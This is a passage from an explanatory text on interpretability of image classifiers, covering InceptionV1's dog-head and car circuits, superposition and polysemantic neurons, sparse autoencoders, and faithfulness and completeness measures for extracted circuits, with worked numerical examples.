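A more elaborate circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads and spans four layers. For three of those layers, it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the neurons on one pathway inhibit those on the other. The circuit ends in neurons that take positive input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

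A small example shows what the inhibition does. Let $x$ be the evidence for a left-facing head at some place in the picture and $y$ the evidence for a right-facing head at the same place, and let

$$L = \text{ReLU}(2x - 2y), \quad R = \text{ReLU}(2y - 2x), \quad \text{head} = \text{ReLU}(L + R).$$

A clear left-facing head, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, gives $L = 2$ and $R = 0$, so the head neuron has activation 2. A clear right-facing head also gives 2. When both kinds of evidence are present, with $x = y = 1$, $L$ and $R$ are both zero, so the head neuron's activation is zero too. The head neuron thus computes the logical operation "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Olah and colleagues note that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties.

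How closely a circuit resembles XOR depends on the strength of the inhibition. If the 2 in each negative term becomes $k$, so that $L = \text{ReLU}(2x - ky)$ and $R = \text{ReLU}(2y - kx)$, the head neuron has these activations:

| Inhibition $k$ | Left only | Right only | Both | Behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | a sum of the evidence |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | "or" |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | "exclusive or" |

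With strong inhibition, the neuron stays inactive for a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that fits both directions equally well. A real head faces one way, so this makes the detector more selective. InceptionV1 also has direct connections from detectors for some parts of the head to the later head detectors. These connections bypass the left and right pathways, so a jumble might still activate InceptionV1's head detectors to some extent.

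The weight grids also encode position. Some neurons in the circuit detect a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only if it is on the correct side. In the last step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the combined neuron in areas that extend from its centre in different directions, so the snouts can meet at the same point. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent could find this solution, since the network could have responded to any mixture of eyes, fur and snouts.

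Early layers also take unions over cases. The six-weight edge detector from the first section responds to an edge only when the bright side is on the left. A second detector with all the signs swapped responds only when the bright side is on the right, and a neuron that adds the two responds to both edges. InceptionV1's second layer contains neurons of this kind. The arithmetic is the same as for the dog heads with $k = 2$, because the two inputs to the final neuron are again the positive and negative parts of a single difference.

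### Windows above, wheels below

In mixed4c, a neuron that detects cars has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its grid and from wheel detectors in the lower part. It therefore responds more strongly to a wheel below a window than to a wheel above one.

With these weights, the neuron requires both parts only if a negative constant cancels the contribution of either part alone. Suppose windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower part each add 1. With no constant, wheels alone give an activation of 1 and a whole car gives 2. With a constant of −1, wheels alone give zero and a whole car gives 1, so the neuron behaves like a logical "and". Interpreting a circuit therefore requires looking at the constants and the usual strength of the inputs, as well as the weights.

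This circuit is harder to follow from the next layer on, because the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs.

### From features to the class score

InceptionV1's last step is the easiest to interpret because each logit is a weighted sum with no ReLU after it. Each term $w_{ck}a_k$ is channel $k$'s contribution to the logit for class $c$, and the contributions add up exactly.

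The size of a channel's contribution depends on the baseline the researcher chooses. For example, suppose a snow channel has a weight of 1 in the difference between the wolf and husky scores, and its activation is 2.0 on one photograph and 1.8 on an average photograph. The channel adds 2.0 to the wolf score's lead compared with a photograph that doesn't activate it, but only 0.2 compared with an average photograph. Researchers make the same choice when they pick between zero ablation and mean ablation.

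Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a contribution to one class's logit matters only relative to contributions to the other classes' logits. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore subtracts the average logit over all classes before measuring what affects the score of one class.

That study traces the score for Granny Smith apples through a vision transformer, using a different method from the InceptionV1 work. It takes its features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. It also doesn't read the weights between features directly. For a single picture, it estimates how much an earlier feature $u$ affects the class score $m$ through a later feature $d$ with the product

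$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over many pictures. The last factor is how unusual the activation is, and the two derivatives estimate how a small change in it would pass through $d$ to the score. The researchers kept the three most important features in each layer.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith, the features kept in layers 0 to 5 mainly detect green. Detectors of round shapes appear in layer 6 and a feature for round fruit in layer 8. A feature in layer 9 is active only for Granny Smiths, and it dominates the class score from there to the output. In another example, the feature for freight cars draws on features for containers, wheels and graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet but isn't part of what makes something a freight car. Keeping only three features per layer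 makes the diagram readable but can omit much of what affects the score.

### Arrangement, or a sum of parts?

The dog-head circuit depends on where the parts are. A simpler classifier could add up the evidence from eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appear, and might do nearly as well on ImageNet.

InceptionV1's last step is itself of this simpler kind. Averaging each channel over its $N$ positions before applying the class weights gives the same result as averaging afterwards:

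$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \sum_k w_{ck}\,a_k(p).$$

Each position has its own score for the class, and the logit is the average of these scores plus a constant. Any check on the arrangement of parts has to happen in earlier layers, where a single activation can depend on a large part of the picture.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't make such a check over long distances. They changed a ResNet-50 so that each activation in the last convolutional layer depends only on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The resulting BagNets score each patch separately and average the scores. With 17-pixel patches, the correct class was among the top five guesses for 80.5% of pictures, the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, which cover about 2% of a 224 by 224 picture, the figure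 was 87.6%, compared with about 90% for a single InceptionV1.

Because a BagNet does not use the arrangement of patches, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Its most informative patches for the tench, a fish, often show fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Arrangement can still matter within a patch, because the eyes and snout of a dog that is small in the picture may fit into one 33-by-33-pixel patch.

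The BagNets' accuracy shows that a classifier can do well on ImageNet with little information about how the parts of a picture are arranged. To find out whether ordinary networks also work this way, Brendel and Bethge tested several of them. In one test they covered patches of a picture with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up evidence from separate parts, the drop in the class score from covering all the patches equals the sum of the individual drops. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, came close to this for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more, which suggests that they combine information across larger distances.

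Another test scrambled pictures with a texture-synthesis method that destroys the overall shape of objects but keeps local patterns. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. The method keeps statistics of a network's hidden activations, so it may preserve the information that VGG-16 uses. The method doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, and the result may not extend to them.

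These findings are compatible with the dog-head circuit, because a network can contain detectors that depend on arrangement and still get most of its class score, for most pictures, from local evidence. The 2019 evidence also comes from convolutional networks that are now old. In vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found features that are active only in particular rows, columns or patches, and one that responds to the left side of objects, so the information needed to check an arrangement is available. But when the researchers build their circuits, they average each feature over all the patches, which removes most of the information about where it was active. Their Granny Smith circuit would look the same whether the network checks that the green and the roundness belong to one object or merely adds them up.

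In a classifier that only adds up local evidence, a snowy patch raises the wolf score by the same amount whether or not the picture contains an animal. In a classifier with circuits like the one for dog heads, snow might raise the score only when it lies beneath something with legs and fur. Testing a classifier on photographs of empty snowfields would reveal the first kind of reliance on snow but could miss the second.

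### Do other networks learn the same circuits?

Olah and colleagues also proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks, a claim they call universality. If this is true, researchers could compile a catalog of visual features and reuse it for each new network, but if it is mostly false, they would have to study each important network from scratch.

In 2020 the evidence that different networks learn the same features and circuits was anecdotal. Researchers had found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in the same three other networks, and a couple of low-level features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. But similar features could still come from different circuits. To establish that the circuits also match, researchers would have to find matching features over several layers of several networks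 and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

The 2025 study of vision transformers makes some progress on this. In the second layer of one transformer, it found a family of curve detectors, each for a particular angle, that together cover all angles. It then traced one later curve feature back to the input. Colour contrasts lead to a line detector, line detectors lead to a simple curve detector, and curves and lines together lead to a detector for the upper half of a curve. The study calls this sequence mechanistically similar to the circuits in InceptionV1, although the two designs differ greatly.

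This is better evidence than a list of similar-looking neurons, because it covers several layers and a very different design. But it is one worked example, and it shows estimated effects between dictionary features, not matching weights. The study also found a difference between the designs. Because the transformer divides images into square patches, which a convolution doesn't do, one corner detector in its first layer is active only when the corner fits inside a single patch.

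According to the study, features in later layers progress from colours and lines to parts and whole objects, as they do in convolutional networks. This is a much weaker form of universality, because two networks could both have dog-head detectors in their late layers even if only one has separate pathways for left and right.

### Testing a reading by editing the weights

Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In the dog-head example with $k = 2$, setting the inhibitory weights to zero should leave the output at 2 for clear left-facing and right-facing heads, but raise it from zero to 4 for conflicting evidence. Removing $R$ should leave the output at 2 for left-facing heads and reduce it to zero for right-facing heads. A more general account, such as "these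 neurons help to recognise dogs", lets us predict only that accuracy will fall.

Olah reports an experiment like the second one. Removing the neuron for right-facing heads with necks caused InceptionV1 to misclassify animals that face right, though he gives no error rates. Damage to any important neuron might cause some errors, so the result fully supports the reading only if animals that face left mostly keep their correct labels.

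A failed prediction can be hard to interpret because the experiment tests two claims together, one about what the neuron computes and one about how much the class score depends on it. Right-facing dogs could have kept their labels even if the neuron detected right-facing heads, because the direct connections from eyes and snouts might have carried enough of the signal to make up for its loss. To separate the two claims, an experimenter can also record the activation of the next neuron in the circuit, which can be predicted from the first claim without assumptions about the rest of the network.

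If a circuit is small enough, we can make some predictions about it without an experiment. In the example with $k = 2$, the head neuron's activation is $2|x - y|$ for all values of $x$ and $y$, including values that no photograph has produced. But this certainty covers only the circuit. Olah and colleagues accept that claims about circuits are much smaller in scope than claims about a whole network's behaviour, though they expect that enough work could connect the two.

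Explaining a whole network through its circuits takes considerable work. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, and wrote that no one understood any non-trivial neural network. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical study of such explanations, contrasts the ten curve detectors with a whole network of five to six million parameters. It also raises the possibility that a large network doesn't divide usefully into parts, because each part's behaviour depends heavily on many others. Circuits would then explain small subsystems such as curve detection, but together might never explain why the network labelled an image "wolf".

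## Neurons with several meanings and how to separate them

We can interpret the weights between two neurons only if we know what each neuron detects, and many neurons in InceptionV1 don't seem to detect any single thing. Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e (4e:55) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

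### One connection, 25 possible meanings

A neuron can respond to several kinds of picture without being polysemantic. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron detects dog heads whether they face left or right. Olah and colleagues call any neuron that responds to several cases "multifaceted", and use "polysemantic" only when the cases are unrelated. The distinction depends on whether anyone can find what the cases have in common, which has since been disputed for neuron 4e:55.

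Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because a single connection between two of them stands for many pairs of meanings. If each neuron has five meanings, the connection stands for 25 pairs. Suppose 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, had a positive weight to a later neuron that responds to whiskered animals and tractors. The weight might exist because a cat's face is evidence of whiskers, because a car's front resembles a tractor's, or for both reasons. The weight would also make every car front count as slight evidence of a whiskered animal, and other connections would have to cancel that effect.

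In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) try to measure how common such neurons are. They take the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron and check whether they fall into distinct groups. Their index multiplies three scores: how well separated the groups are, how well they match labelled categories, and how different their meanings are according to CLIP. In a ResNet-50, later layers scored substantially higher than early ones. The index itself may cause part of that trend, since groups of edges or colours are unlikely to match labelled categories of objects.

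### Superposition

The car detector in mixed4c suggests how polysemantic neurons arise. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over dog neurons and others instead of keeping an equally clear car detector. If the network had trouble telling cars from dogs, mixed4c would not have a clear car detector. Olah and colleagues conclude that the network mixes the signals because this saves neurons, and they call this superposition. A later layer can still recover the dog signal as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

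A small example shows how this can work. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, ask why some neurons match a single feature while others don't. Take two neurons and three features, and give each feature a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

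The network stores the features by adding up the directions of those that are present. A later neuron reads feature $j$ by taking the weighted sum of the two activations, with the numbers in $d_j$ as weights. The results depend on how many features are present:

| Features present | Two activations | Three readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
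| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The later layer recovers a single feature perfectly. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength. Three cancel out, so the layer can't distinguish them from a picture with none of the features. The scheme therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. If two features each appear in 1% of photographs, independently, both appear in only one in 10,000. The example needs activations that can be negative, like those in a transformer's residual stream.

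Packing in more features causes worse errors. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that store five concepts, and says that "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". This happens if the five directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, with apple between dog and heart. A concept on its own gives a reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours, so the later neurons need a constant of about −0.31 to ignore them. When dog and heart are both present, their readings are only 0.19 each, while apple's is 0.62, so only apple is still above zero after the constant is added and the ReLU is applied.

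A layer with $n$ neurons can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically have an overlap of about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the triangle.

Superposition would make a snow signal hard to find in a wolf–husky classifier. Sharing neurons causes the least interference between features that rarely occur together, so snow might share its neurons with kitchens or keyboards, and the photographs that activate any one of those neurons most might not show snow. Removing one of these neurons would remove only part of the snow signal. If the wolf score then changed only slightly, this could be mistaken for a small reliance on snow.

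*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, two neurons might store two features along perpendicular directions that each lie halfway between the neurons' own directions. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The random rotation of AlexNet's channels had a similar effect without adding any features.

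### Cats and cars, or pointed shapes?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the original circuits research, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects one thing, a pointed V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

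Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If that is right, the car signal in the dog neurons is worth re-examining, because some of those neurons may detect a pose that cars and dogs share.

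The flames and pool tables are good evidence for the new reading, since nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". But cat legs, the third item on the original list, fit a V shape less obviously. Olah and colleagues had considered whether the neuron responds to something cats and cars share, but rejected the idea because the neuron's visualizations show eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Plain drawings of V shapes, like the drawings used for the curve detectors, would help decide between the two readings. If they activate the neuron as strongly as cat faces do, fur and metal contribute little.

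Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still attributes polysemantic neurons to superposition. Cammarata's figures for how many neurons have one main meaning come from language models, and he calls them preliminary. Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with one broad meaning, such as "pale and smooth", can still mislead someone looking for snow.

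### Separating the meanings of one neuron

Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network so that each polysemantic neuron became several neurons with one meaning each. One later method is based on the idea that if a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, different earlier channels should be responsible in each case. The method finds the part of the network that produces each strong activation, groups activations produced by similar parts, and treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron. It has worked on polysemantic neurons in ResNets trained on ImageNet. Another approach changes the network itself, replacing one channel with several that each respond to one concept. *DUNE* (2026) aims to separate neurons without making the network's predictions worse.

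To check the results, *DUNE* shows vision-language models two grids of pictures and asks which grid is more coherent. Each grid contains the nine pictures that most strongly activate a unit. This method can compare many units, but only by their top examples.

These methods start from a neuron, so they may miss a feature that contributes a little to many neurons but dominates none of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

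A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a whole layer. Let $x$ be the layer's $n$ activations at one position in a picture. The SAE rewrites $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary, which usually has more than $n$ entries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the calculation for two common types. The type that uses a top-k rule works in these steps:

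1. The encoder computes a score for every entry, $z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.
2. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. Any negative scores among the $k$ also become zero. The result, $a$, lists how active each entry is.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activations as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one entry's direction, and $a_i$ sets how much of that direction to add.
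4. The reconstruction loss, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals.

Training adjusts the SAE's weights by gradient descent to reduce this loss over many activations, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. This requires no labels. After training, researchers examine and name the entries with the same tools they use for neurons.

The other type applies a ReLU to every score and replaces the limit $k$ with an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |a_i|$, added to the loss. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active but usually makes the reconstruction less accurate.

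The triangle shows why this can recover features that no neuron represents alone. With $k = 1$ and the entries $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the SAE rebuilds each single feature exactly. A dictionary made of the two neurons would need both neurons for features 2 and 3. If a picture contains few of the many features a network can represent, a few entries can describe it only if they have suitable directions, so the limit on active entries pushes training towards those directions. When features 1 and 2 occur together, however, one entry can't rebuild $x$ exactly. Using half of $d_1$ leaves 75% of the squared length of $x$ unexplained. A fourth entry for the combination would remove this error, but such entries are one source of trouble in practice.

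### A check against the curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on each of InceptionV1's first five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b, which are the best-understood part of an image classifier. Each SAE had two to eight times as many features as its layer had neurons, and was trained on about 5 billion activations. Most positions in a photograph, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so she sampled positions with large activations more often.

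This is a useful check because researchers already knew what to expect from the curve detectors. Gorton found entries that closely match the known neurons in mixed3b, and others that fill several of the gaps between their orientations. She tested them with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, so the result doesn't depend on judging photographs by eye.

Neuron 359 in mixed3b, one of those that respond to curves in two orientations, separates mainly into two entries for single curves and one for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve entry was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with a larger L1 penalty. The double-curve entry became weaker and the single-curve entries became stronger. This supports her suspicion, but also shows that the list of features depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

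Other neurons also separated into simpler parts. A second-layer neuron that earlier researchers could not categorise split into entries for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex line patterns. One boundary detector that responded more strongly when one side was fur split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, so it doesn't show what share of polysemantic neurons an SAE can separate.

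An SAE's results also depend on which neurons it is trained on. In mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton trained on only one branch of the module (the convolutions of a single size) because she expected each feature to stay within a branch. When she later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, even the most concentrated entry had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch she had used. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so they suited single-branch training better than most features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers. An SAE trained on one layer would capture only part of such a feature, a problem that cross-layer transcoders are meant to address.

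### Sparse autoencoders in vision transformers

Since 2025, much of the work on SAEs for images has used vision transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on residual-stream vectors from randomly chosen patches, so researchers can see where in a picture an entry is active. It treats each entry as a hypothesis and says an explanation should be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments, and precise enough to let a researcher change the model's behaviour.

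A monosemantic entry has a single meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each entry by how similar an image model's representations are for the pictures that activate it. This score can identify an entry that responds to both cats and cars, but it can't show whether an entry for snowy scenes responds to the snow or to the pale light, since the pictures would be similar either way.

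*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ambiguity is common in fine-grained pictures. Two entries can be active on nearly the same photographs and in the same places, even though one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. To tell them apart, the researchers raise or lower one entry's activation and use a decoder to turn the changed patch vectors back into a picture. The visible change suggests what the entry represents.

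They tested the explanations on 1,000 entries for each dataset. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can view images, had to pick which of two similar photographs activated the entry more, so guessing would be right half the time. For entries from DINOv3, a vision transformer, on photographs of North American birds, it was right 62.8% of the time with a written description and 66.3% with top examples. Adding photographs with low activations raised this to 73.0%, and adding the edited pictures raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, the edited pictures lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. The low-activation photographs therefore helped more than the edited pictures did. A short description such as "snow" leaves out much of what determines an entry's activation.

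### Entries that split and entries that merge

In a larger dictionary, one entry may split into several narrower ones. A snow entry might become separate entries for fresh snow on the ground, snow on branches and trampled snow in shade. If each adds 0.4 to the wolf score's lead over the husky score, together they add 1.2, but removing any one lowers the lead by only 0.4. A list ranked by effect might place all three below an entry for ears. To measure reliance on snow, a researcher has to find the related entries and remove them together.

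An entry can also be too broad to match a concept on its own. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3's vectors for pictures of ten ImageNet classes and scored how well the entries matched each class. They used F1, which combines the share of the pictures activating an entry that belong to the class with the share of the class's pictures that activate the entry, and has a maximum of 1. In one ReLU dictionary, the best single entry for the tench scored 0.446. Requiring five entries to be active together raised the score to 0.768. The study covered 15 concepts, made up of the ten image classes and five ratings of written reviews. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 scored best with several entries, but for 12 of the 15 the best overall score came from a single top-k entry.

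Absorption is more dangerous for someone looking for a shortcut. It occurs when a general entry stays inactive on some of its own cases because a more specific entry is active on them instead. Zhang and colleagues studied an entry in a language model that roughly detects an "s" near the start of a piece of text. It missed 682 of the pieces that begin with "s", and an entry for "st" was active on 306 of those.

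The same thing could happen with wolves and snow, because the L1 penalty is lower when one entry represents both. Let $w$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit vectors for wolf and snow. A wolf in snow gives $w + s$. Two separate entries would each have activation 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. One entry that points along $w + s$ gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. Under a top-k rule, the merged entry uses one of the $k$ places instead of two. Its advantage grows as wolves appear in snow more often in the training photographs.

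A researcher might then find a clean entry for snow that is inactive on photographs of wolves, and wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use snow to recognize them. Comparing the entry's activation on snow with and without a wolf would reveal the problem. The merged entry also needs care, since the photographs that activate it most all show wolves in snow, and removing it takes away information about both wolves and snow.

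Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that entries can also change when the SAE is retrained, and they treat entries only as candidate features. An entry for snow that appears in several training runs is better evidence than one that appears in only one.

### Untrained networks and the part left unexplained

SAEs can find entries that look interpretable even in transformers with random weights, and the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these entries from ones that reflect learned computation. This may be because the input already consists of many sparse features in superposition, which a random network largely preserves. The experiments used language models, but the concern is at least as serious for images, where snow is often visible in the pixels as large pale areas. A researcher can check by training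 another SAE on the same classifier with its weights randomised. If a similar snow entry appears, finding one in the trained classifier is weak evidence about what training added. The trained classifier might still use that signal, so the comparison doesn't show whether it relies on snow.

An SAE also leaves part of the activations unexplained. The original vector is the reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. If researchers passed only $\hat{x}$ to the rest of the network, the loss of $e$ could change the output by itself, and they might mistake this for the effect of the entry they were studying. Gu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original vector and adding only the change they want. To multiply the activation $a_i$ of one entry by $\gamma$, they compute

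$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\,a_i\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the entry's direction. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the entry's contribution and leaves everything else in place.

"Everything else" includes any information about snow in $e$. Such information can remain even when the error is low, because the loss depends on squared length. If the snow signal is a tenth as long as the whole vector and at right angles to the rest, it accounts for only 1% of the squared length, so an SAE that reproduces 99% of the squared length could miss it entirely. Researchers can test for this by training a simple classifier to recognise snowy pictures from $e$ alone. If the classifier succeeds, the wolf score may still depend on snow after they switch off every snow entry in the dictionary.

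## When an extracted circuit is faithful to the network

The published diagrams of InceptionV1's circuits, such as the one for the car detector, show only a few of the many connections. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies leaving out the others and how much of the detector's behaviour remains without them. Answering these questions requires running the network with only the chosen connections and comparing the results with those from the full network. A program can make this comparison for thousands of connections, so it can also select which ones belong in the circuit.

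### Early automatic methods

Hamblin and colleagues worked with kernels, the grids of weights that connect one channel to another. They scored each kernel by multiplying its output by how strongly the target channel would respond to a small change in that output. They then kept the highest-scoring kernels, set the rest to zero, and measured how well the target's activations on 2,000 photographs correlated with the original ones.

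One AlexNet channel depends on 12,864 earlier kernels, but a circuit with 13 of them produced activations highly correlated with the channel's original ones. The small circuit seems to respond to a magenta dot at the middle right of the channel's window, whereas the feature visualization suggested something far more complex. This channel was unusually simple. Removing a large share of the kernels from other channels' circuits destroyed much of their original behaviour.

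The method can also test whether a neuron is polysemantic. In a version of AlexNet trained to have sparse connections, one channel responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one circuit that preserves its response to terriers and another that preserves its response to metal. As they removed more kernels, each circuit lost its response to the other category first, and the two circuits had little in common after the first layer. When the team split the same pictures at random into two mixed groups, the resulting circuits were nearly identical. If a channel responds to a feature its categories share, such as the V shape proposed for InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, sorting the pictures by category should also give nearly identical circuits.

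Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, started from example pictures instead of a target neuron. Their program scores links between neurons in neighbouring layers in a similar way, then keeps the neurons in each layer that link most strongly to those kept in the next. From 100 photographs of cars, it recovered the whole car circuit that people had found by hand, along with other neurons that respond to cars.

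They also trained InceptionV1 on composite pictures, such as a tabby cat next to pyjamas, and cut the circuit for one concept. Accuracy fell sharply on the classes that contain that concept, while cutting neurons chosen for their large weights had a negligible effect. This result comes from only one retrained network, but it suggests that the largest weights, which hand-drawn diagrams tend to show, can be a poor guide to what affects the output.

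Automatic extraction has since become routine for language models. The software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms. For images, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extends Hamblin's approach from single features to whole output categories.

### Activation patching

Most newer methods depend on activation patching, which differs from ablation in where the replacement value comes from: it is the same component's activation on another picture. The experimenter needs a clean picture, which contains what the network is supposed to respond to, and a corrupted picture, which lacks it. The experimenter runs the network on both pictures and records the activations. The network then processes the clean picture again with one component's activation taken from the corrupted run,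 and the experimenter measures how the output changes.

For example, the clean picture might show a wolf in a forest, and the corrupted one the same forest without the wolf. If patching one attention head lowers the wolf logit by 1.5, that head was passing on information about the difference between the pictures, and this information had raised the logit by 1.5. Information that is the same in both pictures doesn't affect this measurement.

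Patching can also target a single edge. Contributions to a transformer's residual stream add up, so the experimenter can change an earlier component's contribution to the input of one later component and leave it unchanged for all the others.

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) uses this to search for circuits in language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the program starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, replacing the clean activation on each edge with the corrupted one. If the output barely changes, the program removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit.

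### Faithfulness and completeness

To check a circuit $C$, a researcher first chooses a measure $m$ of the network's behaviour, such as the wolf score's lead over the husky score. Let $m(C)$ be its value when the circuit works normally and everything outside it is ablated. Let $m(\text{full})$ be its value for the intact network and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when every component is ablated. Then

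$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Completeness is the same ratio for $\overline{C}$, the network without the circuit:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour. Suppose the wolf score's lead is 5 in the intact network, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit working, and 1.8 with only the circuit ablated. The faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The completeness is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.2, so the rest of the network can still produce a fifth of the lead that is lost when everything is ablated. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports similar values, 0.95 and 0.2, for an 11-neuron circuit in a language model.

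We need both numbers because one component can compensate when another is removed. Suppose the wolf score depends on an ears component and a snow component, and a proposed circuit contains only the ears component.

| How ears and snow combine | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds half of the score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either one is enough for the full score | 1 | 1 |
| The score needs both | 0 | 0 |

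In the second case the circuit is perfectly faithful, but the network would also output "wolf" from snow alone. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that many different circuits may be equally faithful, while a circuit that is also complete should be relatively unique. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) defines completeness more strictly: the circuit and the full network must keep giving similar outputs whichever components are removed. Checking every possible removal is impossible, since a circuit with 100 edges has about $10^{30}$ subsets.

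Averaging can also hide a circuit's errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages the differences over many inputs before dividing, so a circuit that gives a lead one point too high on half the pictures and one point too low on the rest would still have a faithfulness of 1. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that normally lower the score.

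### Extracting a circuit for each class

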